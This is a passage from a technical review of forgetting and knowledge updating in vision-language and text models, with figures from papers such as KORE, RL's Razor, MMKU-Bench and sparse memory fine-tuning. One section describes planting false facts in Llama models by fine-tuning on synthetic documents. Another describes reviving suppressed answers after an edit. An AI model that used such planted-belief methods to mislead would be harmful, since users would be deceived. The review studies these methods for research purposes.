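Replay was the most effective remedy on MMEVOKE. It mixed in examples from LLaVA-1.5's own training data equal to 10% of MMEVOKE's size, or about 940. With LoRA, this cut the average loss on the 12 benchmarks from 25.7% to 6.8% and restored instruction following to 62.3. So few examples could hardly have retaught the model to follow instructions, which suggests that it still had the ability. MoELoRA cut the average loss to 8.3%, although its score for reading text in images fell by more than a third. EWC and LwF helped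 little, with losses of 23.0% and 23.2%.

The researchers also tried adding more versions of each training item. Adding one version that retold the summary in new words raised the share of correct answers by 11% in relative terms, whereas replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 6%. On entities, adding another real photograph raised the share by 43%, while mechanical changes such as rotating the original lowered it by 47%. With three retellings, the average loss in general ability shrank to 20.7%, but instruction following fell further, to 23.6.

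### KORE: more varied material and protected directions

Replay and MoELoRA retain more than plain LoRA partly because they learn less. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *KORE*, report learning and retention side by side for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Method | New facts, answer present (%) | New facts, F1 (%) | Average on 12 older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.9 | 9.3 | 46.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 18.0 | 15.2 | 31.7 |
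| LoRA | 15.2 | 18.3 | 33.5 |
| LoRA with replay | 11.4 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| EWC | 15.5 | 19.4 | 35.1 |
| LwF | 14.6 | 20.0 | 35.4 |
| MoELoRA | 6.5 | 12.2 | 40.5 |
| KORE | 30.7 | 41.3 | 40.0 |

MoELoRA kept most of its old abilities but learned almost nothing. Its retention scores also differ between the two papers, which share several authors. It scored 65.0 on instruction following in the MMEVOKE paper and 35.0 in this one. Replay looks better, since it gave a quarter fewer correct answers than LoRA but had almost the same F1.

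KORE changes training in two ways. The first expands each MMEVOKE item into a dialogue of up to ten exchanges written by GPT-4o, along with recognition questions, captions and short factual questions that use newly collected photographs. This trains the model to give short answers as well as long ones.

The second change restricts LoRA to directions that old inputs rarely use, much as AlphaEdit does for single edits and M-ORE does for sequences of them. Jiang and colleagues run 256 examples of general visual tasks through the model and collect the inputs $X$ to each layer, with $C=XX^\top$. They want the addition to leave the layer's outputs on these inputs unchanged:

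$$(W_0+BA)C\approx W_0C,\qquad\text{which holds if}\qquad AC\approx0$$

As in AlphaEdit, they use the directions with the smallest singular values, and take $r$ of them as the columns of $\hat U$. They then project the original weights onto these directions and split the result into two factors:

$$W_0\hat U\hat U^\top=U^*\Sigma^*(V^*)^\top,\qquad B=U^*\sqrt{\Sigma^*},\qquad A=\sqrt{\Sigma^*}(V^*)^\top$$

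$BA$ does not start at zero, so they subtract its initial value from $W_0$ to leave the model unchanged before training. They then freeze $A$ and train only $B$. An old input $x$ with $Ax\approx0$ produces almost the same output as before, no matter how $B$ changes. The method needs only a small sample of old-style data, not the original training set, but it protects only inputs that resemble the sample.

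Removing one part at a time shows that the two changes do different jobs. The scores below average the two measures of new facts.

| Version | New facts | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| KORE | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| Without the expanded material | 14.6 | 40.2 |
| Without the constraint | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Nearly all of KORE's gain in learning comes from the expanded material. The constraint recovers about four points of general ability but lowers learning by about three. The comparison with replay is uneven because the replay run used the original MMEVOKE items, not the expanded material. Replay combined with KORE's material would be a fairer comparison and might do better than KORE.

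The KORE paper also casts doubt on one of MMEVOKE's findings about augmentation. As in MMEVOKE, retelling the text scored higher than replacing words (20.3 against 15.6). But real photographs and mechanical changes to the images both scored 18.3 over the full benchmark, above plain LoRA's 16.8.

A newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was harder to update. LoRA raised its score on the new facts only from 12.3 to 14.3, while its average on the older benchmarks dropped from 66.9 to 38.2. With KORE, it scored 27.1 on the new facts and 58.3 on the older benchmarks. Replay kept the older average higher, at 63.9, but the model scored only 15.1 on the new facts.

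### Reinforcement learning and distance from the original model

The methods so far add protection to supervised fine-tuning. Another line of research asks whether a different kind of training would forget less to begin with. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward tells the training algorithm which to make more likely. If $\pi$ is the model and $\pi_\beta$ the source of the written answers, the two losses are

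$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\beta}[\log\pi(y\mid x)],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

The advantage $A(x,y)$ is the answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same question. This training is called on-policy because its examples come from the current model.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the text-only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model, to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, then compared runs that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left older skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning substantially weakened them.

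The paper relates forgetting to the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model, measured on questions from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

To test this, the researchers built a small problem with many correct answers. A network was given a picture of a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity, so "2", "4" and "8" were all correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by how much worse it became at this. When they plotted forgetting against the divergence, the results of both training methods fell on one curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%.

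Reinforcement learning's only advantage is that it keeps this divergence small. Supervised training on correct digit labels, calculated to be as close as possible to the network's original predictions, caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. The amount of forgetting depends on how far the target answers are from what the model would already write.

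Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found the same contrast when they trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven visual question-answering datasets in turn. After supervised training on all seven, accuracy on the first dataset, ScienceQA, had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1%. Accuracy on MMMU, a general test of college-level questions with images, fell from 52.1% to 40.1% with supervised training but rose to 54.2% with reinforcement learning.

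Their supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain part of the gap. This objection doesn't apply to *RL's Razor*, which compared many settings. Lai and colleagues offer another explanation, that reinforcement learning makes few harmful updates on questions beyond the model's ability. They found that an explicit penalty on divergence was not the main cause. This is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' account, in which the divergence stays small without a penalty.

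According to Lai and colleagues, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) shows that including reasoning steps in the answers of supervised training examples can also reduce forgetting.

Reinforcement learning's protection against forgetting has limits. *Taming the Implicit* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with several reinforcement learning methods forgot much more when successive multimodal tasks differed greatly. Its proposed method, RAPO, explicitly controls the risk of each update and needs no data from earlier tasks. RAPO reduced final forgetting by 79.8% compared with the method it was built on.

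### Whether the rule extends to facts

Skills and facts differ in how much freedom training has. A mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions, some of which the model would already write fairly often. A question about who holds a post has one answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the original model gives to all correct answers together, and $q$ the probability it should give them after training. The smallest possible divergence is then

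$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For $q=0.98$, this is 1.27 if the model was already right half the time, but 3.82 if the correct answer had a probability of 1%. By this measure, teaching an unknown fact changes the model more than improving a skill it partly has, even when the fact is taught in the way that changes the model least. The value is the same whether the other 99% was spread over many answers or concentrated on one outdated answer. *RL's Razor* tested only skills, but if the rule holds for facts, the formula predicts that replacing a fact need not cause more forgetting than adding one with an equally improbable answer.

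Ordinary reinforcement learning also struggles to teach a fact the model doesn't know, because it can reward only what the model writes. GRPO, the method used in both studies above, compares several answers to each question. If the model has a 1% chance of writing the correct answer, a group of eight answers will lack it 92% of the time. All eight then get the same accuracy reward, so the reward does not favor any of them.

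Self-distillation avoids this problem by showing the fact to a copy of the model. In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the teacher is the model with an example or passage $c$ in its prompt, and the student is the model without it. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions towards those the teacher makes for the same text:

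$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

In practice, taking the divergence in the other direction gave the best results. On a tool-use task, the teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a supervised fine-tuned model.

They then taught the text-only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's knowledge cut-off. The indirect questions in the table, such as which countries needed international aid that year, depend on the new facts without naming them. Scores are in percent.

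| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Continued training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

Training on raw articles hardly worked, which agrees with KORE's finding that models need training on facts in several forms. A model trained by self-distillation did nearly as well as one that had the article available. The paper's main results on forgetting come from its experiments with skills, where self-distillation preserved general abilities much better than supervised training did. Together, the experiments show that self-distillation can add facts and that it can protect abilities, but they did not measure both in the same run.

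Self-distillation also depends on how well the model uses its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than supervised training with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. It took about four times as long to train. With a replaced fact, the teacher would have to answer from the new article instead of giving its stored answer. The disaster experiment didn't test this because the model had no earlier answers.

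*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the claim that the student should write its own answers. On programming tasks, a student trained with the paper's on-policy method learned the task and forgot less than one trained with GRPO. A student given supervised training on the same teacher's answers learned less and forgot more.

The most direct evidence about facts comes from sparse memory fine-tuning, which limits how many weights each fact can change. Lin and colleagues replaced one feed-forward layer of a text-only model with a memory of a million slots. Each token uses only 32 slots per attention-like head, but some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. To leave those alone, the method scores each slot $i$ by how often the current batch uses it and how rarely ordinary text does:

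$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

$c(i)$ counts the slot's uses in the batch, $B$ is a set of 1,000 background batches, and $n_i$ is the number of those that use the slot. For the same number of uses in the new batch, a slot that appears in 4 background batches scores about 50 times as high as one that appears in 900. The method updates only the 500 highest-scoring slots. It needs a record of which slots ordinary text uses, but it doesn't replay that text.

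The researchers taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts and measured how well it still answered questions from a different factual dataset. Its F1 score on that dataset fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. Training on facts can therefore make a model lose access to many other facts, and LoRA prevents little of this loss. Differences in optimiser explain a small part of the gap between methods. Sparse memory forgot less even when all methods used the same optimiser, and switching it to a simpler one improved it further.

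This model had its memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models and reports that they quickly learn question-answering data with minimal forgetting. In the same tests, fully fine-tuned models learned little and became much worse at mathematical reasoning.

These experiments make it likely that limiting how far a model departs from its original behaviour helps it retain facts as well as skills. But they don't establish the divergence rule for facts, because the sparse-memory study tested facts without measuring divergence, and the vision-language study of reinforcement learning tested tasks rather than facts. Neither study replaced an answer that the model had correctly learned.

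### Right answers from the wrong evidence

Much multimodal research on forgetting concerns continual instruction tuning, in which a model learns a series of tasks, such as reading charts and then answering questions about documents. These experiments measure whether the model can still do the earlier tasks, not whether particular facts are up to date. On CoIN, a benchmark for continual instruction tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost an average of 32.6 points on earlier tasks when researchers trained it on each task in turn with LoRA.

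*Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (Chen, Xiao and Tang, July 2026) showed that accuracy scores can fail to reveal another kind of loss. A model may keep answering questions about a chart correctly after it has stopped reading the chart and started relying on the wording of the question. Its answers will then be wrong when the chart shows something unusual.

To detect this, they hide one source of evidence at a time, such as parts of the picture, the text in it or the labels on a chart. If $\Delta_m$ measures how much hiding source $m$ changes the model's predictions and worsens its answer, the model's reliance on that source is

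$$r_m=\frac{\exp(\Delta_m/\tau)}{\sum_n\exp(\Delta_n/\tau)}$$

Suppose that, with $\tau=1$, hiding the chart has an effect of 2 and hiding the question's content words has none. The model's reliance on the chart is then 0.88. If later training changes the two effects to 0.5 and 1.5, reliance on the chart falls to 0.27, even if the answer stays the same. Chen and colleagues count a case as hidden forgetting when accuracy on an earlier task has barely fallen but reliance has shifted by more than a set threshold.

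The researchers first trained LLaVA-1.5 on eight stages of visual tasks. Distilling the earlier model's answers reduced the average loss of accuracy from 2.7% to 1.6%, but 66.3% of the comparisons between earlier and later versions showed hidden forgetting, against 14.4% for plain LoRA. Part of that contrast follows from the definition, because forgetting counts as hidden only when accuracy holds up. To avoid this problem, a later analysis looked only at comparisons where accuracy held up. With answer distillation, 64.7% of these still showed hidden forgetting. The main source of evidence had changed for 35.9% of the answers that stayed correct.

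The RCL method also penalises changes in reliance during training. It reduced hidden forgetting to 10.8% of those comparisons and changes in the main source of evidence to 14.6%. It stores no old examples but takes 1.56 times as much computing as ordinary training. On CoIN, it reached a final accuracy of 65.0%, compared with 28.7% for plain LoRA and 59.1% for the best earlier method that stored no examples.

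RCL uses the previous version of the model as its standard, so it will also preserve that version's flaws. When a fact is updated, preserving reliance could help keep the answer tied to the person in the photograph, a tie that Han and colleagues found MEND edits often break. But RCL was tested on tasks rather than updated facts, and a method that preserves old predictions could also make it harder for the model to learn a changed fact.

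### Google's sleep framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, June 2026) combines several of these ideas in a training cycle. The model processes new material while "awake". During "sleep", it receives little or no new input and trains on text it generates itself. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the paper as a way for language models to keep integrating new facts.

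The model has a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. If a fast block updates ten times for every update of the next block, its older contents could disappear before the slower block stores them. Consolidation is meant to prevent this, in three steps:

1. The system computes the fast block's next weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small low-rank expert to the slower block. The model before the update acts as teacher, and the model with the fast block's new weights and the added expert acts as student. Training adjusts only the new expert until the student behaves like the teacher.
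3. It applies the fast block's update and clears the temporary experts that earlier sleep periods had added there.

The distillation uses the student's own output, as in self-distillation. A further reinforcement learning stage gives the student the start of a passage written by the teacher and rewards a continuation close to the teacher's in meaning and wording. The added expert works like the mixtures of experts described above, and freezing everything else protects older weights. The drawback is that parts of the model gradually grow.

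In the next phase, "dreaming", the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. While it writes, the system activates a random extra expert to encourage unusual combinations of knowledge. The system then selects the most promising passages, along with a few random ones, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each selected passage. If the copy improves on a test task, the system rewards the original model for writing that passage. This extends SEAL, an earlier method in which a model learns to write its own training material.

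In the main factual test, a model trains on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, then answers questions about them without seeing the passages. Scores are the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage or on 200 together.

| Method | 1 passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
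| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the self-generated practice, which SEAL already had. The full sleep cycle adds only 2.2 points to SEAL's result for one passage and 3.0 points for 200 passages, and more than half of the answers are still wrong. The table doesn't show what the model forgot while learning the passages.

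The evidence that consolidation helps with retention is stronger. Models learned to translate two languages in succession, Manchu and Kalamang, which their original training had not covered. A model that learned only from its prompt lost most of its gains when it had to learn both. With three levels of consolidation, the model did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. In mathematics, consolidation raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.6% for a simpler form of self-distillation. On abstract visual puzzles given as text, the full cycle solved 80% and SEAL solved 72.5%, but the test had only eight held-out puzzles.

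None of these main experiments gave the model images or tested whether it could replace a correct fact with a newer one. SQuAD passages add information without contradicting anything the model is known to have stored. A consolidation step that trains the updated model to behave like an earlier version could hinder replacement, unless the earlier version already gives the new answer. Self-generated practice could also hinder it, because a model that still tends to give the old answer may include that answer in its own training material.

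## Experiments comparing replaced facts with new facts

Most training experiments add new facts and most editing benchmarks replace existing ones, so readers can learn little about which kind of update is harder or does more damage by comparing their results. MMKU-Bench, which Fu and colleagues released in March 2026, tests both kinds in one experiment. Its 25,792 items consist of about 13,500 replaced facts and 12,300 new ones.

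The replaced facts are the invented ones described earlier, which contradict answers that both InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had right. For example, an animal's habitat might change from Canada to Germany. The new facts come from material added to Wikipedia after both models were released. Training and testing use different photographs and question wordings. The researchers trained each model on the two kinds of fact separately, going through the material six times.

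### Scores that disagree about which is easier

The table gives results for InternVL2.5-8B, in percent. An answer counts as right if the output contains it, whereas F1 also penalises extra words.

| Method | Replaced facts: new answer | Replaced facts: F1 | Replaced facts: old answer | New facts: right answer | New facts: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | not given | not given | 100 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
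| Full fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 17.4 | 14.4 |
| LoRA | 29.5 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| SimPO | 33.2 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
| WISE | 6.1 | 6.7 | 39.5 | 6.5 | 13.3 |
| GRACE | 0.6 | 4.0 | 30.2 | 0.3 | 10.0 |

After full fine-tuning, the models' outputs contain the right answer twice as often for replaced facts as for new ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can build on what it already stores about the subject. How the items were selected may also explain much of the gap. Both models had answered the original question about every replaced fact, so they presumably recognised what was in the picture. For a new fact, they also had to learn who or what the picture showed.

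F1 reverses the order, but it's weak evidence that replacing is harder. The outputs are long, which lowers F1 even when they contain the right answer. If every wrong output for a replaced fact scored zero, the outputs with the right answer would still average at most 32%, about the score of a one-word answer inside a five-word sentence. F1 also probably favors the new facts, because their answers include full dates and a model that recalls only the year gets partial credit. The untrained model already had an F1 of 12.0 on these questions. Full fine-tuning added 2.4 points, and LoRA added nothing.

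Models also scored higher on new facts than on replaced facts in multiple-choice questions. Fu and colleagues conclude that the old answer is a strong distractor, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding, from text-only experiments, that edited models often choose the old answer from a list. But before training, a model should score far below chance on replaced facts, because it should pick the old answer nearly every time, and about at chance on new facts. It could therefore improve more on the replaced facts and still end with a lower score on them.

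### Answers that match neither fact

Training removed old answers much more reliably than it installed new ones. After full fine-tuning, 35.2% of InternVL's outputs contained the new answer and 5.5% the old one, so at least 59% contained neither. When the researchers changed the animal's habitat from Canada to Germany, several methods led the model to answer "South America". An outdated answer was once true, and a user may recognise it as outdated, but an answer like "South America" has no source.

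The two editing methods also produced many such answers. With GRACE, InternVL gave fewer right answers on new facts than it had before editing, which suggests that GRACE was applying stored edits to the wrong questions. The WISE results are harder to interpret, because the old answer appeared in only 39.5% of outputs even though WISE hardly changed the model's general skills. Its side memory may have switched on without supplying the right answer. Alternatively, the untrained model's score of 100%, which follows from how the researchers selected the items, may be too high. If they selected them with the original wording and photograph, the model would have scored lower on the test versions even without an edit.

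### Damage to other abilities

Full fine-tuning on replaced facts did more damage than full fine-tuning on new ones. The table shows five of the 11 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | InternVL before | After replaced facts | After new facts | Qwen before | After replaced facts | After new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME, general visual skills | 1,688 | 499 | 1,091 | 1,692 | 394 | 1,163 |
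| OCRBench, reading text in images | 88.7 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 88.4 | 64.0 | 75.9 |
| MMMU, college-level questions | 53.6 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 52.6 | 35.3 | 47.3 |
| MIA-Bench, following instructions | 81.8 | 62.8 | 72.7 | 80.4 | 56.7 | 69.3 |
| HallusionBench, describing what isn't there | 67.9 | 34.3 | 59.8 | 65.2 | 16.9 | 28.2 |

InternVL scored lower after replaced facts than after new ones on all 11 benchmarks. LoRA showed the same pattern on most of them, scoring 985 on MME after replaced facts and 1,515 after new ones.

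WISE kept InternVL's MME score above 1,670 in both cases. But the edited model gave the new answer for only 6.1% of replaced facts, and on new facts it scored just 1.5 points higher than the untrained model. An editor that teaches a model so little is unlikely to disturb its other abilities. The researchers note that such editors usually handle at most 3,000 edits in a row, far fewer than this test required.

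Fu and colleagues attribute the extra damage from replaced facts to conflict between the new answers and what the models had stored. Their experiment can't establish this, because the two sets of facts differ in several other ways. The replaced facts mostly concern plants, birds and buildings, while celebrities make up the largest group of new facts. The replacement answers are also false, and some are implausible, whereas the new facts are true. The models also learned more of the replaced facts. If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original behaviour, as Shenfeld and colleagues found for skills, training that changes more answers should do more damage whether or not those answers contradict what the model had stored.

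Learning varied somewhat by subject. InternVL gave the new answer for 32.7% of replaced facts in biology and 42.9% in architecture. On new facts, it scored between 15% and 17% for celebrities, films, albums and sports events. These two sets of subjects don't overlap, so the gap between them could come from the subject or the kind of update. Both halves of the benchmark include stadiums, bridges, churches and museums, so comparing results on only those would be an easy first check.

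Some of the damage also looks like a change in how the models answer. SimPO trains a model to prefer the new answer over the old one or another wrong answer. When Fu and colleagues used it to teach Qwen replaced facts, the model's score on POPE's yes-or-no questions fell from 86.4 to 23.2, less than half of what guessing would score. The model had probably become biased towards one answer or stopped answering yes or no.

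### Contradictory and compatible updates in text

Text-only experiments can match the replaced and new facts more closely. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025, *In Praise of Stubbornness*) trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more, using simple statements based on the CounterFact benchmark. In GPT-2 small, accuracy on the first 2,000 facts stayed at about 93%. They then trained the model on 1,000 statements that contradicted the second batch. Accuracy on the first 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions, fell to 18.2%.

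This is the best evidence that learning contradictory facts causes forgetting, and GPT-2 XL and GPT-J showed the same tendency. But the models learned the contradictory facts after an extra round of training, and under full fine-tuning they needed twice as many passes to learn them as to learn compatible facts. Either difference could cause some of the forgetting.

The number of contradictions doesn't explain the damage. With full fine-tuning, GPT-2 small kept 10.7% of the unrelated facts after learning ten contradictions, 23.8% after 100 and 18.2% after 1,000. If each contradiction added to the damage, ten should have done much less than 1,000. Training hard on a few sentences may itself be harmful.

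The results also depend on which weights the training changes. When Clemente and colleagues updated only the 8,000 neurons with the largest gradients for the new statements, the model learned 98.8% of ten contradictions and kept 59.6% of the unrelated facts. With 1,000 contradictions, this method no longer protected the unrelated facts, and the model kept 19.9% of them.

They also tried two of the editors described earlier. MEMIT kept 96.2% of the unrelated facts after ten contradictions but learned none of the new answers. An editor that learns little can still lose unrelated facts. After 1,000 contradictions, ROME had learned 16.0% of the new answers and kept only 15.2% of the unrelated facts.

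Learning new facts can make a model forget old ones, even when the new facts don't contradict them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a text-only model reached 93% accuracy on held-out facts, then lost about 15 points as it learned facts it hadn't known. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training material, accuracy stayed level.

Palit and colleagues offer an explanation that could apply to MMKU-Bench. In their experiments, the common shift that hid old biographies arose when the new facts' answers were concentrated in one part of the range of possible answers, and it largely cancelled out when those answers covered the whole range. If GPT-4o's invented answers draw on a narrow set of places and other short phrases, they could do extra damage for this reason, even without conflicting with old facts.

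The form of the training text can matter even more. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught the text-only model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. Most contradicted common knowledge, such as one about a metal that melts when cooled. After training on the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones when each fact's training material repeated one statement in two formats, and 46% when the material consisted of 24 varied examples.

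In a further test, they separately varied the material for the first fact and for ten later ones. Varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first fact by 37.6 percentage points, while varied examples for the first fact made no clear difference. The facts were the same in every condition, so the degree of contradiction can't explain the gap. The way an update is written can evidently make a large difference to how much it damages earlier facts.

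### Plausibility and subject matter

Contradiction also comes in degrees. A claim that a golfer turned down a contract conflicts with a few news stories, while a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law conflicts with most of physics. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this difference to test how firmly a model holds a planted fact. They planted 24 false facts of four kinds in the text-only Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, usually one at a time:

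- events after the knowledge cut-off, which contradict nothing in the training data;
- events before the cut-off, which contradict the record but are conceivable;
- subtle technical errors, such as a false account of how Roman concrete repairs itself;
- blatant errors, such as the inverse cube law.

One study compared three ways of getting a model to accept a fact: persuasive instructions in the prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The model then had to use the fact in a practical task, criticise a text that relied on it, and defend it over four turns against another model.

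AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often getting one consequence of a fact right and missing others. Models given the facts in a prompt used them in practical tasks but often gave them up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that training a model to accept facts in its prompt strengthened its belief in them, but not enough to withstand repeated challenges. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept and defended the planted fact unless it was blatantly false.

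Slocum and colleagues also looked inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, for a direction that separates planted falsehoods from real knowledge. Their classifiers detected most of the planted facts but missed all the events after the cut-off and three of the five before it. Those three contradicted the training data, yet the classifiers could not tell them from real knowledge. A model can therefore hold a replacement fact about as firmly as an added one if the replacement is plausible and has enough supporting text. Many of MMKU-Bench's altered habitats are less plausible than a real change such as a new minister, so the benchmark may underestimate how well models learn real replacements. These experiments measure how firmly a model holds the new fact, but not how the training affected its other abilities.

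A fact's subject area also affects how easily text-only models can be changed. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEdit and an unlearning method called ReLearn on 13 models with facts from economics, physics, history and biology. Facts about history resisted change more than facts in some other fields. The position of a fact also mattered. Edits to broad concepts tended to alter related facts that should have stayed the same, whereas unlearning usually failed to spread far enough. The results of a benchmark that compares birds with celebrities will reflect differences like these along with any effect of replacement.

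### Old answers that survive an update

An edited model may still store the answer it has stopped giving. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for such answers in three text-only models edited with ROME and MEMIT. For each combination of model and editing method, they trained a single mask that switches off 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer. The mask made the old answer more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of edits not used to train it. In 60% to 78% of cases, the model's most likely next word returned to what it was before the edit.

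A mask that works on unseen edits can't have memorised their old answers, so the edited models must still store them. However, the unseen edits came from the same ten types of relation as the training edits, which made the test easier. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits work by overpowering the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's new answers had an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers before editing, and later layers attended disproportionately to the edited signal. This supports Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit outweighs the old fact without removing it.

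A suppressed answer can return in ordinary use. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives an example from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After an edit changed its answer about who is president of the United States, the model gave the new name, but it went back to its original answer when the prompt also contained the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

Later edits can also partly revive an old fact. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), researchers erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from the text-only Qwen2-0.5B and then erased two unrelated concepts. The model's loss on the fact, which rises as the answer becomes less probable, went from 0.05 to 8.91 after the first erasure, then fell to 5.21 and 4.85 after the next two. The answer was still very improbable, but it had become more likely without any attempt to restore it. Checking an update only once, right after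 making it, would miss this change.

### Suppressing the old answer

Because old answers persist, several methods explicitly make them less likely. Fu and colleagues tested three such methods. After one of them, SimPO, InternVL gave old answers less often than after ordinary fine-tuning (3.9% against 5.5%), but it also gave new answers slightly less often. Making the old answer less likely evidently doesn't ensure that the model gives the new one.

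A method called LightEdit suppresses the old answer while the model is writing. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, store new facts as text outside a text-only model. A classifier selects the stored facts that bear on a question and adds them to the prompt. LightEdit then compares the model's prediction with the new fact to its prediction without it. For each candidate first token $x$, the rule amounts to

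$$\text{score}(x)=\log p(x\mid C,q)-\alpha\log p(x\mid s,r)$$

where $C$ is the new fact, $q$ the question, $s$ and $r$ the subject and relation, and $\alpha$ the strength of the suppression. Suppose the old answer still has a probability of 0.5 with the new fact in the prompt and had 0.8 without it, while the new answer has 0.4 and had 0.01. With $\alpha=0.5$, the old answer scores −0.58 and the new one 1.39, so the new answer wins although it was the less probable of the two.

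On CounterFact, LightEdit gave the new answer to 99.7% of the edited questions and 81.4% of reworded ones, and it preserved 97.8% of unrelated answers. LTE, which trains a model to use retrieved edits but lacks LightEdit's suppression step, reached 97.5% on the edited questions, so retrieval probably accounts for most of the success. Because LightEdit doesn't change the model's weights, the old answer returns whenever the classifier fails to select the stored fact.

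*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses training text that states that the new fact replaces the old one. One prompt has a language model write an article that establishes the new answer and explicitly replaces the old one. Another is used to check that the article describes the old answer as incorrect or outdated. Unlike a bare statement of the new fact, such an article shows how the two answers are related. But the instructions also call for the new answer to be the only truth for the question, and a model trained this way could end up wrong about the past. Clemente and colleagues recommend keeping both answers with their dates, as people remember that Pluto used to count as a planet.

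### Between photographs and text

Fu and colleagues also tested whether updates carry over between photographs and typed questions by replacing each image with the subject's name in the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after full fine-tuning.

| Model and kind of fact | Trained and tested with images | Trained with images, tested with text | Trained with text, tested with images |
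|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, replaced | 35.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 |
| InternVL, new | 17.4 | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen, replaced | 38.4 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen, new | 18.2 | 13.6 | 14.7 |

Success on replacements learned from photographs fell by nearly half when the question came as text, while success on those learned from text fell by about a fifth or less with photographs. Training on text alone would therefore carry over better than training on photographs alone, for example when updating a minister's post. However, the table has no scores for training and testing with text, so some of the loss on text questions may be because those questions are harder.

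After training on photographs alone, InternVL gave the old answer to just 6.0% of typed questions. The loss of the old answer seems to have carried over to text better than the new answer did. This conclusion would be firmer if the researchers had reported how many of the typed questions the untrained models could answer.

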